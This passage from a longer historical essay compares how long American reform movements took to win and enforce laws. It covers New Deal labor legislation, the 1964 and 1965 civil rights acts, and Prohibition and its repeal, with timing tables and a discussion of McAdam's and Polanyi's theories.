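Senator Robert Wagner of New York proposed a stronger law in 1934, but it stalled. He tried again after the Democrats gained seats that November, and Roosevelt signed the Wagner Act on July 5, 1935. It required employers to bargain with the union that a majority of their workers chose, and created a National Labor Relations Board to enforce that duty. Political scientist Michael Goldfield later argued that the strikes and the fear of more unrest produced the act. Theda Skocpol and Kenneth Finegold gave more weight to the 1934 election and to the collapse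 of the National Industrial Recovery Act, which the Supreme Court struck down in May 1935.

Many employers expected the Court to strike down the Wagner Act too, and disregarded it. In February 1937 Roosevelt, newly re-elected by a landslide, proposed adding up to six justices. In March the Court upheld a state minimum wage, and in April it upheld the Wagner Act by five votes to four in a case against the steelmaker Jones & Laughlin. Justice Owen Roberts, who had voted against New York's minimum wage in 1936, was in both majorities. He denied that he had given in to Roosevelt. The justices had taken their private vote on the minimum wage after the election but before Roosevelt announced his plan.

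Frances Perkins, the labor secretary, had kept a draft wage and hours bill in her desk until the Supreme Court might accept it. Roosevelt sent a version to Congress in May 1937, and the Senate passed it in July. Republicans and conservative Democrats then held it up in the House Rules Committee, which decides whether bills reach a vote. Samuel (2000), in *Troubled passage*, argues that divisions among the unions also delayed the bill. Some union leaders feared that a minimum wage would become a maximum, and the AFL opposed boards that would set wages industry by industry. In the confusion, the House voted 218 to 198 in December to send the bill back to committee.

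Southern voters helped revive the federal wage and hour bill. On May 3, 1938, Claude Pepper, a Roosevelt supporter, easily won the Florida primary for the Senate over an opponent of the New Deal. Three days later, the bill's supporters took two hours and 20 minutes to collect the 218 signatures needed to force it out of committee. Roosevelt signed the Fair Labor Standards Act on June 25. It set a minimum wage of 25 cents an hour and a standard week of 44 hours, with higher pay for overtime, and it banned oppressive child labor. Members of Congress had proposed 72 amendments, nearly all to weaken the bill, and the law applied to industries with only about a fifth of the labor force.

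### What made the American lag longer?

In the table, organization in Britain begins with the revival of the short-time committees in 1831. For the Massachusetts law it begins with the Lowell petitions, and for the federal laws with the founding of the AFL, the first national labor federation to last. Starting with the Knights of Labor instead would add 17 years to the federal figures.

| Law | Condition-to-law | Organization-to-law | Law-to-enforcement |
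|---|---|---|---|
| Factory Act, 1833 | 62 years | 2 years | No clear date |
| Ten Hours Act, 1847 | 76 years | 16 years | 6 years |
| Massachusetts hours law, 1874 | 84 years | 29 years | 5 years |
| Wagner Act, 1935 | 145 years | 49 years | 2 years |
| Fair Labor Standards Act, 1938 | 148 years | 52 years | 3 years |

The last two enforcement figures run to the years the Supreme Court upheld the laws, 1937 and 1941. Both federal acts fit Goldstone's finding that successes cluster during national crises.

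The right to vote explains less of the difference between Britain and the United States than one might expect. Most British mill workers could not vote in 1847 and relied on the support of Tory landowners and sympathetic manufacturers. Many working men in Britain gained the vote only in 1867 or 1884. Most white American men could vote by the 1840s, yet they waited about 90 years longer than the British for a national hours law.

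Opponents could stop a labor law at more points in the United States than in Britain. When a British court misread an act, as the Exchequer did in 1850, Parliament could correct it within months. A Supreme Court ruling on the Constitution bound Congress and every state until the justices changed their minds or reformers won an amendment. Federalism also raised the fear that employers would move to states with weaker rules. In 1938 an Indiana congressman complained that canneries in his state had to compete with Georgia canneries where women worked ten hours a day for $4.50 a week.

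Southern states also kept most Black citizens and many poor whites from voting, so their representatives had little reason to serve the lowest-paid workers. The acts of 1935 and 1938 left out farm and domestic work, which employed a large share of Black workers in the South. Congress did not extend the minimum wage to any farm workers until 1966.

The lack of inspectors delayed British reformers the most. Parliament accepted the principle of limiting children's hours in 1802, and Robert Owen's 1815 draft bill included paid inspectors, but none took office until 1833.

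### Does society protect itself automatically?

In *The Great Transformation* (1944), the economic historian Karl Polanyi explained these laws as part of a "double movement" in which governments and businesses extended markets to labor, land and money, and people then sought protection from the damage. He thought this reaction was spontaneous because countries with very different governments, including Victorian Britain and Bismarck's Germany, passed similar protective laws without any common plan.

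Polanyi dated England's competitive labor market from 1834, when a new Poor Law cut back the relief payments that had supplemented low wages. He thought society began to protect itself almost at once. Counting from 1834, the Ten Hours Act took only 13 years. But Parliament had passed the Factory Act a year before the new Poor Law, and the Manchester magistrates had limited apprentices' hours 50 years before it. The British dates fit a response to factories better than a response to the new Poor Law.

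He attributed the American delay to free land, which lasted until about 1890, and to open immigration, which lasted until the First World War. While both lasted, he argued, Americans had less need of government protection. Whaples found that lower immigration explained about a fifth of the fall in working hours around the war, which supports part of this argument. But the Lowell workers asked for protection in 1845, when free land was plentiful, and the legislature refused them.

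The delay for hours laws was 76 years in Britain and 148 in the United States. If the response were automatic, countries with similar factories should have passed similar laws after roughly similar delays. The dates support a weaker version of Polanyi's claim, in which people demand protection fairly soon after factories spread, but political institutions determine how long they wait for it. His theory sets no time limit, so a law passed after 148 years confirms it as well as one passed after ten. The theory can suggest that a reaction will come, but it doesn't help much in predicting the date.

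## How long did the American civil rights movement take to win the 1964 and 1965 acts?

The Civil Rights Act of 1964 passed 55 years after the founding of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) in 1909, and the Voting Rights Act passed a year later, in 1965. Southern members of Congress had defeated every civil rights bill between 1875 and 1957. The mass campaign in the South began with the Montgomery bus boycott of December 1955, about nine years before the first act and ten before the second.

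### Courts, migration and a threatened march

Black southerners boycotted segregated streetcars in most major southern cities between 1900 and 1906, before the NAACP existed, according to Morris's *A Retrospective on the Civil Rights Movement* (1999). None of those boycotts ended segregation. The NAACP, the first national organization created to fight segregation, worked mainly through Congress and the courts.

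In the mid-1930s the NAACP's leaders planned a long legal campaign against segregated schools, and by 1935 they had hired Charles Houston to direct it. The sociologist Doug McAdam attributes the plan partly to President Franklin Roosevelt's appointments to the Supreme Court (McAdam 1999, *Revisiting the U.S. Civil Rights Movement*), but Roosevelt appointed his first justice in 1937, so the appointments can only have encouraged work that was already under way. The lawyers began with law schools and graduate schools, where southern states could least plausibly claim to offer Black students an equal education. They won cases in Missouri in 1938 and Texas in 1950. On May 17, 1954, in *Brown v. Board of Education*, the Court ruled segregated public schools unconstitutional, 19 years after Houston started and 45 years after the NAACP's founding.

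Meanwhile the cotton economy declined, especially after 1930, and Black southerners moved north in huge numbers. Most left states where they could not vote and settled in seven industrial states, including New York and Illinois, that often decided presidential elections. McAdam calculated that the Republicans would have won in 1944 and 1948 if the Democratic and Republican shares of the Black vote had been reversed. Migration to cities in both the North and the South also enlarged Black churches and community organizations, and Morris thinks this growth made it possible to organize protests quickly.

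The movement won its first big concession by threatening to march. In January 1941 A. Philip Randolph, who led a union of Black railroad porters, proposed a march on Washington against discrimination in the defense industries, which were hiring heavily as the country armed. Thousands prepared to go. On June 25, six days before the planned march, President Roosevelt banned racial discrimination in defense jobs by executive order, and Randolph called the march off. Winning the order took five months, but the committee that Roosevelt set up to enforce it had little power, and Congress let the committee expire in 1946. Congress did not ban job discrimination in private industry generally until 1964, 23 years after the order.

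McAdam overlooks this order when he writes that Roosevelt stayed silent on racial matters throughout his presidency. He contrasts Roosevelt with Harry Truman, who in July 1948 ordered the gradual desegregation of the armed forces. Truman's support for civil rights drove southern Democrats to run their own candidate against him that year. McAdam thinks Truman took the risk because of the Cold War. Soviet propagandists were using American racism to win over other countries, and American diplomats were pleading for reform. In December 1952 the Justice Department argued in its *Brown* brief to the Supreme Court that racial discrimination was helping Soviet propaganda.

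The Cold War probably mattered, but McAdam underrates Truman's reasons at home. McAdam himself calculates that Truman owed his victory to Black voters. Truman's advisers had told him in 1947 that those voters could decide several northern states. In March 1948, four months before the order, Randolph told a Senate committee that he would urge young men to refuse to serve in a segregated army. Diplomacy, votes and the threat of protest all gave Truman reason to issue the order, so this case can't show which mattered most.

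### The law that took 104 years

The NAACP's campaign against lynching was far less successful. Local authorities rarely prosecuted lynch mobs, so in 1918 Leonidas Dyer, a Republican congressman from St. Louis, introduced a bill to make lynching a federal crime. The House passed it in January 1922, but southern senators blocked it with a filibuster, and its supporters gave up that December. The House passed similar bills in 1937 and 1940, but the Senate passed neither. Roosevelt would not support them, telling Walter White, the NAACP's secretary, that southern committee chairmen would retaliate by blocking his economic program.

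Congress finally made lynching a federal crime in March 2022, in a law named after Emmett Till, a 14-year-old from Chicago whom white men had murdered in Mississippi in 1955. Lynchings had been rare for decades by then, so the date of the law is a poor indicator of when the danger receded.

In 1965 the NAACP's anti-lynching campaign was 47 years old and still unsuccessful, so any count of how long the organization waited should include it alongside *Brown* and the two acts. The main obstacle to both the lynching bills and the Civil Rights Act was the filibuster, which took a two-thirds vote to end. Supporters of a civil rights bill first reached that majority on June 10, 1964, by 71 votes to 29.

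### From Montgomery to Selma

On December 5, 1955, Black residents of Montgomery, Alabama, stopped riding the city's segregated buses. Led by Martin Luther King Jr., a 26-year-old minister, they stayed off for more than a year. Morris argues that the boycott moved power from lawyers and judges to ordinary people, because it needed a whole community to take part. Judges still decided the outcome, though. The boycott ended after the Supreme Court ruled for Black women in Montgomery who had sued the city in February 1956.

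On February 1, 1960, four Black students sat down at a whites-only lunch counter in Greensboro, North Carolina, and within a month sit-ins had become a mass movement across the South. In May 1961, Black and white volunteers known as the Freedom Riders rode interstate buses into the South to challenge segregation in stations, and white mobs attacked them.

King's organization, the Southern Christian Leadership Conference (SCLC), began its Birmingham campaign in April 1963. In early May the police turned dogs and fire hoses on marchers, many of them children, in front of news cameras. President John F. Kennedy, who had proposed only a modest civil rights bill in February, went on television on June 11 to ask for a law against segregation in public places. Morris cites a count of 758 demonstrations and at least 14,733 arrests in 186 cities in the ten weeks after the Birmingham confrontation.

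The Selma campaign sought a voting law. On March 7, 1965, Alabama officers tear-gassed and beat people setting out to march to the state capital. Eight days later, President Lyndon Johnson asked Congress to pass such a law.

The table shows how long protesters waited for a federal response and for a law that met their demand.

| Protest | First major federal response | Wait | Law meeting the demand | Wait |
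|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned march, January 1941 | Order on defense jobs, June 1941 | 5 months | Civil Rights Act, July 1964 | 23 years |
| Montgomery, December 1955 | Supreme Court ruling, November 1956 | 11 months | None needed after the ruling | – |
| Sit-ins, February 1960 | None | – | Civil Rights Act, July 1964 | 4 years 5 months |
| Freedom Rides, May 1961 | Ban on segregated bus stations, September 1961 | 4 months | None needed after the ban | – |
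| Birmingham, April 1963 | Kennedy's speech, June 1963 | 10 weeks | Civil Rights Act, July 1964 | 15 months |
| Selma, March 1965 | Johnson's speech, March 1965 | 8 days | Voting Rights Act, August 1965 | 5 months |

A president, a federal agency or the Supreme Court responded within a year to five of these six protests, while Congress usually took much longer. The table makes protest look more effective than it was because it leaves out campaigns that got no response. In Albany, Georgia, hundreds of protesters went to jail in 1961 and 1962 and won almost nothing. Morris blames conflict between the SCLC and the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC), which students from the sit-ins had formed. The local police chief also avoided the public violence that later drew attention to Birmingham.

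The work behind the Voting Rights Act also took longer than the five months that followed the Selma marches. SNCC organizers had been trying to register voters in Selma since 1963. After the November 1964 election, which gave northern Democrats more seats, Johnson told his attorney general to prepare a voting bill. The attack on the marchers probably sped up that bill and may have made it stronger.

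### McAdam's model

In *Political Process and the Development of Black Insurgency, 1930–1970* (1982), McAdam explained why mass protest began in the 1950s rather than decades earlier. In his political process model, a movement emerges when three conditions come together. The first is an expanding political opportunity, a change that weakens the established order or gives an excluded group more bargaining power. For Black Americans, this came from migration to the North and the votes they cast there. The second is organization that lets the group use the opportunity, and here McAdam emphasized Black churches, Black colleges and the southern chapters of the NAACP. The third is a shared belief that conditions are unjust and that people can change them by acting together, which he called "cognitive liberation."

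His evidence included a count of events summarized in the *New York Times* index from 1955 to 1970. He reported in *Tactical Innovation and the Pace of Insurgency* (1983) that protest peaked after activists introduced new tactics and declined once their opponents learned to counter them. In *Political Opportunities and African-American Protest, 1948–1997* (2003), Jenkins, Jacobs and Agnone used the nonviolent protests in his count and extended the series in both directions. These are their yearly totals, converted from logarithms.

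| Year | Protests | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 1954 | 1 | *Brown* ruling |
| 1955 | 7 | Montgomery boycott begins |
| 1956 | 51 | Boycott ends |
| 1957 | 27 | |
| 1958 | 16 | |
| 1959 | 11 | |
| 1960 | 162 | Sit-ins |
| 1961 | 93 | Freedom Rides |
| 1962 | 76 | Albany campaign ends |
| 1963 | 133 | Birmingham |
| 1964 | 44 | Civil Rights Act |
| 1965 | 240 | Selma, Voting Rights Act |
| 1966 | 61 | |

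The peaks of 1956, 1960 and 1963 fit McAdam's claim that new tactics led to surges in protest. The Freedom Rides were also a new tactic, but 1961 had fewer protests than 1960. Yearly totals may be too coarse to show a surge that lasted a few weeks.

The newspaper recorded only some of the protests, with 133 events for all of 1963, while the count that Morris cites has 758 in ten weeks. Some of the gap arises because Jenkins and colleagues usually counted a protest lasting several days as one event. Missing protests would distort the trend only if the share missed changed over time. The later decline may partly reflect reduced coverage, since Oliver et al. (2022) note in *Black Protests in the U.S.* that the movement continued after the 1960s but appeared much less often in the news.

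McAdam wrote in 1999 that his own model listed conditions without explaining how they combined, and that it gave too little weight to threats and to events abroad. He also thought researchers had taken the churches' role for granted. Many Black ministers were politically conservative, and in Mississippi they remained an obstacle to organizers well into the 1960s. Activists had to persuade a congregation that protest was part of a church's purpose before they could use its members and meeting places.

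### Rival explanations and a statistical test

Before the 1970s, most sociologists explained movements as spontaneous and largely irrational reactions to social strain. The civil rights movement's planning and many organizations did much to discredit that view. Morris gives political opportunity a smaller role than McAdam's book did. He accepts that the northern vote, the Cold War and television made protest more likely to succeed, but he credits victory to the disruption that Black communities organized. In his account, courts and presidents were mostly reacting to those communities from 1955 on.

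*Understanding the Civil Rights Movement*, a 2022 essay in the journal *Catalyst*, interprets McAdam's book as a largely materialist account, in which economic forces and class interests lie behind all three conditions. The collapse of cotton supports that interpretation, since it set off much of the migration that created the northern Black vote. But economic change took decades, so it can't explain why the number of protest events jumped from 11 in 1959 to 162 in 1960.

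*Mobilizing the Single-Case Study* praises McAdam's data but suggests that his concepts may be flexible enough to fit almost any outcome. In *Conceptualizing Political Opportunity*, Meyer and Minkoff (2004) found that results for civil rights protest and policy varied considerably depending on how they defined political opportunity.

Jenkins and colleagues tried to measure political opportunity for every year from 1948 to 1997, and used regression to estimate how much each factor affected the number of protests. In their first model, protests were about 2.3 times as common under divided government, when neither party controlled both Congress and the presidency. They were also more common when a Democratic president had many northern Democrats in Congress. Each additional Black member of Congress was associated with about 11 percent fewer protests, presumably because Black Americans now had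 an easier way to be heard.

These results give only limited support to the theory of opportunity. In the study's data, at least one of the two favorable conditions (divided government, or a Democratic president with northern allies) held in 48 of the 50 years, so these conditions can't explain much of the rise and fall of protest.

The study's evidence on the Cold War is weaker still. Protests were more than 11 times as common in pre-1968 years when a sitting Republican president or vice president ran for the White House. Jenkins and colleagues reason that such candidates were under diplomatic pressure to support civil rights, which encouraged protesters. But the only such years were 1956 and 1960, the years of the Montgomery boycott and the sit-ins. The model cannot separate the effect of a Republican campaign from the effects of other events in those years.

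Protest generally rose with NAACP membership but not with the growth of Black churches. This fits McAdam's later point that churches had to be won over, which membership counts do not measure. NAACP membership fell from roughly 400,000 in 1948 to roughly 200,000 in 1951, so organizational strength did not build steadily toward Montgomery. Grievances also affected protest, which increased with racial income inequality and with Black unemployment up to about 12 percent, but declined at higher unemployment rates.

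The study explains how often people protested but not how soon they won. McAdam's model also deals mainly with how movements emerge. Someone who accepted either account in 1950 could have expected more protest but would have had no basis for predicting success in 1964.

### How quickly the acts took effect

Enforcement was slower where officials could do more to obstruct it. In December 1964, five months after Johnson signed the Civil Rights Act, the Supreme Court upheld the act's ban on segregation in hotels, and many southern businesses had already complied. The ban on job discrimination was harder to enforce because the agency responsible could not sue employers until 1972.

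Schools took longest to desegregate. Baltimore, Louisville and Washington moved most of their pupils into racially mixed schools within a year or two of *Brown*. But farther south, legislatures adopted almost 450 laws and resolutions on desegregation in a decade, most of them meant to delay or limit it. The Civil Rights Project's *Brown at 60* (2014) reports that 99 percent of Black pupils in the South were still in totally segregated schools nine years after the ruling.

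The 1964 act let the Justice Department sue school districts and allowed the government to withhold federal money from those that discriminated. In 1969 the Supreme Court ordered districts to desegregate without further delay. Its 1971 decision on busing in Charlotte, North Carolina, completed a comprehensive set of policies for the South, according to Southern Changes' *Deepening Segregation in American Public Schools* (1997). The Nixon Foundation's *Black History Month President Nixon and School Desegregation* (2016) says that the share of Black southern children in all-Black schools fell from 68 percent in 1968 to 8 percent in 1974. The foundation credits Richard Nixon, though the court orders would have bound any president.

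Counting all-Black schools makes desegregation look more complete than it was, because a school with only a few white pupils is left out of the count. PBS's *The Return of School Segregation in Eight Charts* reports that the share of Black southern pupils in majority-white schools rose from zero to a peak of 43.5 percent in 1988, then fell to 23.2 percent by 2011, slightly below its 1968 level. The Civil Rights Project's researchers blame court decisions that released districts from desegregation orders, while PBS also mentions demographic change.

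Voter registration changed much faster. In 1940, only 3 percent of voting-age Black southerners were registered, and under 1 percent of those in Mississippi, according to the Constitutional Rights Foundation's *Race and Voting*. In the summer of 1964, volunteers persuaded about 17,000 Black Mississippians to apply, and ANCHOR, a North Carolina history site, reports that officials accepted fewer than 10 percent of the applications. Black registration in Mississippi rose from 6.7 to 59.8 percent between March 1965 and September 1967, after rising no more than seven percentage points in the previous 25 years.

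The Voting Rights Act worked quickly because it took decisions away from local officials. According to American Heritage, it suspended literacy tests where fewer than half of adults had registered or voted in 1964. It also provided for federal examiners and required local officials to submit changes in election rules for federal review.

Registration did not immediately bring Black voters political power. Parker's *Black Votes Count* describes how Mississippi's white leaders responded with gerrymandering, at-large elections and the conversion of elected offices into appointed ones. The state did not elect a Black member of Congress until 1986, 21 years after the Voting Rights Act. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down the formula that determined which places needed federal review.

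### Counting the years

For both acts, the table starts condition-to-law time in 1877, when the last federal troops stopped protecting southern state governments.

| Measure | Civil Rights Act | Voting Rights Act |
|---|---|---|
| Condition-to-law | 1877–1964: 87 years | 1877–1965: 88 years |
| Organization-to-law | 1909–1964: 55 years | 1909–1965: 56 years |
| Campaign-to-law | 1955–1964: 9 years | 1955–1965: 10 years |
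| Law-to-enforcement | 5 months for hotels, about 10 years for schools | 2 years for registration in Mississippi |

Counting from *Brown* instead of the 1964 act doubles the school figure to about 20 years. The start of the campaign is also open to dispute. McAdam came to see Montgomery as an escalation of a national conflict that had begun by 1948, when the southern Democrats broke with Truman. Counting from 1948 gives 16 years to the Civil Rights Act. That date suits a study of the whole conflict, including federal officials and segregationists, but 1955 is better for measuring how long mass protest takes, because few people were protesting in 1948.

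Even winning in nine years depended on earlier work. The Montgomery boycotters relied on churches that had grown for decades, a Supreme Court precedent the NAACP had won the year before, and the political influence of Black voters in the North. A movement without these advantages could not count on winning as quickly.

The time taken to win the same law varies widely when counted by organization, as Gamson did. When Johnson signed the Civil Rights Act in 1964, the NAACP had existed for 55 years; the Congress of Racial Equality, which organized the Freedom Rides, for 22; the SCLC for seven; and SNCC for four.

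## Why did Prohibition take decades to win and a few years to repeal?

American clergymen founded a national temperance society in 1826. In January 1919, 93 years later, the states ratified the Eighteenth Amendment, which banned the manufacture, sale and transport of intoxicating liquor. They repealed it in December 1933, less than 15 years later. The final push took between five and six years in both cases, so most of the difference comes from the decades of preparation for Prohibition.

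### From the pledge to the Maine law

Americans drank heavily in the early nineteenth century. By the most conservative estimate cited in *Temperance and Prohibition in America* (Aaron and Musto, 1981), spirits consumption doubled in about 18 years to almost five gallons a person. The American Temperance Society asked people to give up spirits voluntarily, and by 1835 about 1.5 million of the country's 13 million people had pledged to do so. In 1836 radicals persuaded the movement's national convention to condemn beer and wine as well, and New York's temperance groups lost 100,000 of their 220,000 members within three years.

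By then, many campaigners had decided that persuasion would never work on liquor dealers. They petitioned six state legislatures in 1838. Maine banned the sale of alcohol in 1851, and 13 states had prohibition by 1855. Consumption of whiskey and rum had already fallen by at least half between 1820 and 1850, so the pledges and changing tastes probably did more than the bans to reduce drinking.

Sellers in Maine evaded the state's ban on alcohol by charging a high price for a pickle and giving away a drink with it. By 1863 only five of the 13 states that had banned alcohol still did. The movement had needed 25 years to win its first state law and lost most of its gains in about ten. The Civil War also divided the movement, since many northern temperance societies were strongly antislavery.

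### A party of their own

In 1869 the remaining activists founded the Prohibition Party, which ran its own candidates and won 5,600 votes in the presidential election of 1872. In 1873 women in Ohio began kneeling in prayer outside saloons to shut them down, and the following year some of them helped create the Woman's Christian Temperance Union (WCTU). Under Frances Willard, the WCTU also campaigned for women's rights, prison reform and kindergartens. It got school systems across the country to require temperance lessons. As a result, many people who voted on prohibition after 1900 had been taught as children that alcohol burned the skin off the throat.

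The Prohibition Party's vote reached 270,000 in 1892, about 2 percent of the total. Campaigners forced contests over prohibition in three-quarters of the states during the 1880s, but only six states adopted it. Willard wanted an alliance with the Populists, a farmers' party, on a platform that would include votes for women and public ownership of the railroads. Her opponents wanted to campaign on alcohol alone. They won at the 1896 convention, the losers walked out, and the party received less than half its 1892 vote.

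Gamson found that single-issue groups did better than others, but the Prohibition Party did not succeed even after it dropped its other causes. It still asked people to abandon their usual party and vote for a candidate who would lose.

### How the Anti-Saloon League won

The Anti-Saloon League began in Oberlin, Ohio, in 1893 and became a national organization after 1895, according to Ohio State University's *Anti-Saloon League*. It campaigned on one issue but ran no candidates.

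1. Recruit through Protestant churches, which supplied members, small donations and places to speak.
2. Promise those members' votes to any Republican or Democrat who would support the next dry measure, whatever his other views and whether or not he drank.
3. Press the state legislature for local option, a law that lets each town or county vote on banning saloons.
4. Use the dry areas to campaign for a statewide ban.
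5. Once enough states were dry, seek a national ban.

A bloc of voters has more power than a small party. Suppose, for example, that 9,600 voters in a district are evenly split between a Republican and a Democrat, and that another 400 care only about alcohol. If the 400 vote for a Prohibition Party candidate, he gets 4 percent and loses. If they all vote for whichever major candidate promises to support local option, he wins by 5,200 to 4,800. Even politicians who drank understood this. One legislator told a League official that he drank as much as ever but would vote with the League if it supported him.

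The National Endowment for the Humanities' *Going Dry* credits the League with driving seventy Ohio legislators from office. In 1905 the League also helped defeat the state's Republican governor, Myron Herrick, who had weakened a local option bill.

Local option laws let the League win first where it was strongest. Illinois passed one in 1907, and 40 of the state's 102 counties were dry by 1910, according to Citizendium's *Anti-Saloon League*. But a dry area could not easily keep liquor out. In 1890 the Supreme Court had ruled that a state could not stop dealers from importing alcohol and reselling it in its original package, and dealers found ways around the law Congress passed in response. In 1913 the League got Congress to ban liquor shipments into dry states, according to a Macmillan textbook.

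Aaron and Musto's figures show how often the movement had to start again.

| Year | States with prohibition |
|---|---|
| 1855 | 13 |
| 1863 | 5 |
| 1906 | 3 |
| 1913 | 9 |
| 1916 | 23 |

In 1906, after 80 years of campaigning, the movement had fewer dry states than in 1855. It gained 20 more over the next ten years. Voters approved the ban directly in 17 of the 23 states that were dry in 1916, so the League's pressure on politicians can't be the whole explanation. Aaron and Musto conclude that the League organized public demand for a ban but could not have created it.

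### What cleared the way for the amendment

The federal government had long relied on liquor taxes, which gave Congress a strong reason to keep the trade legal. Liquor taxes still raised much more than the income tax of 1913 in its first years, so The Saturday Evening Post's *Why Go Dry* (2019) is too early in dating the end of that reliance to 1913. But the new tax gave Congress a source of revenue it could increase, which it did during the First World War.

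The League announced its campaign for a constitutional amendment in November 1913, and on December 10 more than 4,000 of its supporters marched to the Capitol with a draft. In December 1914 the House voted for it by 197 to 190, which was 61 votes short of the two-thirds majority an amendment needs in each chamber. The League then raised more money and worked hard to elect dry candidates in 1916, according to ckbk's *Political Action*. In December 1917 the House approved the amendment by 282 to 128.

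The United States had entered the war that April. In August Congress barred distillers from using grain and other food to make spirits for drinking, and the League could present a ban on alcohol as a way to save food for soldiers and allies. Most large brewers had German names, and campaigners accused them of helping the enemy. Ohio voters rejected statewide prohibition by 1,137 votes out of more than a million in 1917 and approved it by about 25,000 in 1918, after a campaign that linked brewers to the Kaiser.

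World War I made a difference in a closely divided state like Ohio, but it did not create the dry majority. The drys won 25 statewide votes between 1914 and 1918, 16 of them before the United States entered the war.

Congress sent the amendment to the states on December 18, 1917, and they completed ratification on January 16, 1919. It took effect a year later. The Volstead Act of 1919, which set the rules for enforcement, defined intoxicating liquor so broadly that it covered beer and wine. Only 13 states, with about a seventh of the population, already had a ban this complete, so many people who had voted to close saloons found they had lost beer as well.

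### The campaign for repeal

William Stayton, a former navy captain, and a few associates founded the Association Against the Prohibition Amendment (AAPA) in 1918, before the amendment passed. The association had little money at first. Irénée du Pont, of the Delaware explosives and chemicals family, joined in 1922 by paying the annual dues of one dollar.

By the mid-1920s some rich men who had welcomed Prohibition were turning against it. *Repealing National Prohibition* (Kyvig, 1979) describes Henry Joy, a retired president of the Packard Motor Company who had once belonged to the Anti-Saloon League. Joy decided that the law was unenforceable, and his opposition hardened after federal agents searched his boathouse and seized eleven bottles of beer from an elderly watchman. Pierre du Pont asked officials and factory managers how Prohibition was working. The federal commissioner told him that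 the whole country except Detroit was dry, but his own managers reported bootlegging, and he believed them. These men also feared that a federal government able to abolish one industry would go on to regulate theirs.

The League made another enemy in 1926 when it backed a dry independent against James Wadsworth, a Republican senator from New York who opposed Prohibition. The independent took 232,000 votes, and Wadsworth lost by 116,000 to Robert Wagner, who opposed Prohibition just as firmly. The League gained no dry vote in the Senate, and Wadsworth went on to make 131 speeches for the AAPA.

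In December 1927 Wadsworth invited leading critics of Prohibition to his house in Washington. One committee suggested legalizing beer and wine and leaving repeal for later. Pierre du Pont's committee proposed seeking full repeal immediately and putting the AAPA under a small executive committee, which was how his family ran Du Pont and General Motors. The group adopted his plan on January 6, 1928.

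Voters gave little sign in 1928 that repeal was close. That November, Herbert Hoover easily beat Al Smith, a Democrat who opposed Prohibition. By Aaron and Musto's count, 80 of 96 senators and 43 of 48 governors supported Prohibition. The newspaper owner William Randolph Hearst, a prominent opponent of Prohibition, still thought in 1929 that repeal was out of the question.

In May 1929 Pauline Sabin, whose husband was an AAPA leader, founded the Women's Organization for National Prohibition Reform. It recruited more than a million women, according to a catalogue note from the Hong Kong Polytechnic University Library. The organization gave politicians good reason to doubt their assumption that women voted dry as a bloc.

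After the Depression began that October, the AAPA shifted its emphasis from liberty to money. It claimed that liquor taxes would have raised about $11 billion by the end of 1931, enough to cut the national debt from $16.8 billion to $5.8 billion. In June 1932 John D. Rockefeller Jr., a lifelong teetotaler whose family had been among the League's largest donors, published a letter calling for repeal. That year both major parties promised to let the states vote on changing or ending Prohibition, and Franklin Roosevelt won the presidency after campaigning for repeal.

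The outgoing Congress approved the Twenty-First Amendment before Franklin Roosevelt took office. The Senate passed it by 63 to 23 on February 16, 1933, and the House by 289 to 121 four days later, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Twenty-First Amendment and the End of Prohibition, Part 3* (2023). Most of these senators had won their seats before the Depression. Even if opponents of Prohibition had won every seat contested in 1930, some senators who supported Prohibition in 1928 must have voted to submit repeal to the states.

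Congress also required the states to ratify through conventions of elected delegates. Legislatures had ratified every earlier amendment, and the temperance lobby was still powerful in them. Most candidates for delegate announced their position in advance, so the elections worked as a referendum, and Americans voted for repeal by about 15 million to 4 million. Utah became the 36th state to ratify on December 5, 288 days after the House vote.

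### Counting the years

The table counts Prohibition's organization-to-law time from 1869 because the 1826 society sought pledges, not a law. The condition the repeal campaign opposed was Prohibition itself, which took effect in January 1920.

| Measure | Prohibition | Repeal |
|---|---|---|
| Condition-to-law | About 1800–1919: about 119 years | 1920–1933: 14 years |
| Organization-to-law | 1869–1919: 50 years | 1918–1933: 15 years |
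| Campaign-to-law | 1913–1919: 5 years | 1928–1933: 6 years |
| Law-to-enforcement | Never fully enforced | Same day for the federal ban |

Repeal was more than three times as fast as Prohibition when counted from each movement's first lasting national organization, but slightly slower when counted from the start of the final campaign. By the first count, Prohibition took 50 years, almost the same as the 51 for women's suffrage, whose national organizations also date from 1869. Counted from the Anti-Saloon League's national expansion in 1895, Prohibition took 24 years.

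Repeal was slower in some states. The Twenty-First Amendment let each state keep its own ban, and Mississippi kept its ban until 1966.

### Why did repeal need less preparation?

The AAPA's wealth is the most popular explanation for the speed of repeal, but total spending can't explain it, because the repeal campaign won with much less money than the drys had spent. Kyvig found that the AAPA's total income over its last six years roughly equaled the League's budget for a single year near the end of the League's campaign. The AAPA did have rich donors. The three du Pont brothers gave it about $397,000 between 1928 and 1932, more than Rockefeller had given the League between 1900 and 1919. These donors may have mattered more for their reputations, since men who ran large companies were hard to dismiss as friends of the saloon.

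Repeal probably came faster mainly because many Americans already opposed Prohibition. Temperance campaigners in 1826 had to change the habits of a country where farm workers received spirits as part of their pay. Repeal campaigners didn't have to persuade people to start drinking, because millions of Americans had drunk legally before 1920 and many had continued, especially in the cities. Their main task was to turn a widespread private preference into votes.

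Repeal was also a simpler demand. Dighe's *Reversal of Fortune* recounts that Rockefeller offered no substitute for Prohibition in his 1932 letter because he thought Americans would never agree on one in advance, and that tying repeal to an alternative would make it much less likely. People who wanted state liquor stores could vote with those who wanted private bars, and the states would settle the details later. The League had used a similar approach when it attacked saloons, which many moderate drinkers disliked, rather than drinking itself, but this became a weakness once the Volstead Act banned beer too.

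Repeal campaigners could also point to a failure that voters had seen for themselves. Federal convictions under the Volstead Act rose from about 1,200 a month in its first 18 months to about 3,100 a month in the year to June 1926. Some of that rise may have come from the extra money Congress spent on enforcement. In 1921, the government fired 100 agents in New York for misconduct.

Prohibition was less of a failure than it appeared. Historians now accept that drinking fell, by a third to a half according to the estimate Aaron and Musto quote, although Rockefeller wrote that it had generally increased. The death rate from cirrhosis among men dropped from 29.5 per 100,000 in 1911 to 10.7 in 1929. Aaron and Musto also found no convincing evidence that Prohibition caused a crime wave. Voters judged the law by the bootleggers and corrupt agents they read about, and the drop in deaths was much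 harder for them to notice.

The Depression best explains why repeal came in 1933. The opposition, the donors and the evidence of failure don't explain the date, because all were present in 1928, when dry candidates won nearly everywhere. In the Depression, incomes fell, so the income tax raised less, and the government again needed the liquor revenue it had been able to give up a decade earlier. This fits Goldstone's argument that successes cluster in national crises. Politicians may also have changed sides because they saw others doing so, as theories of opinion cascades describe.

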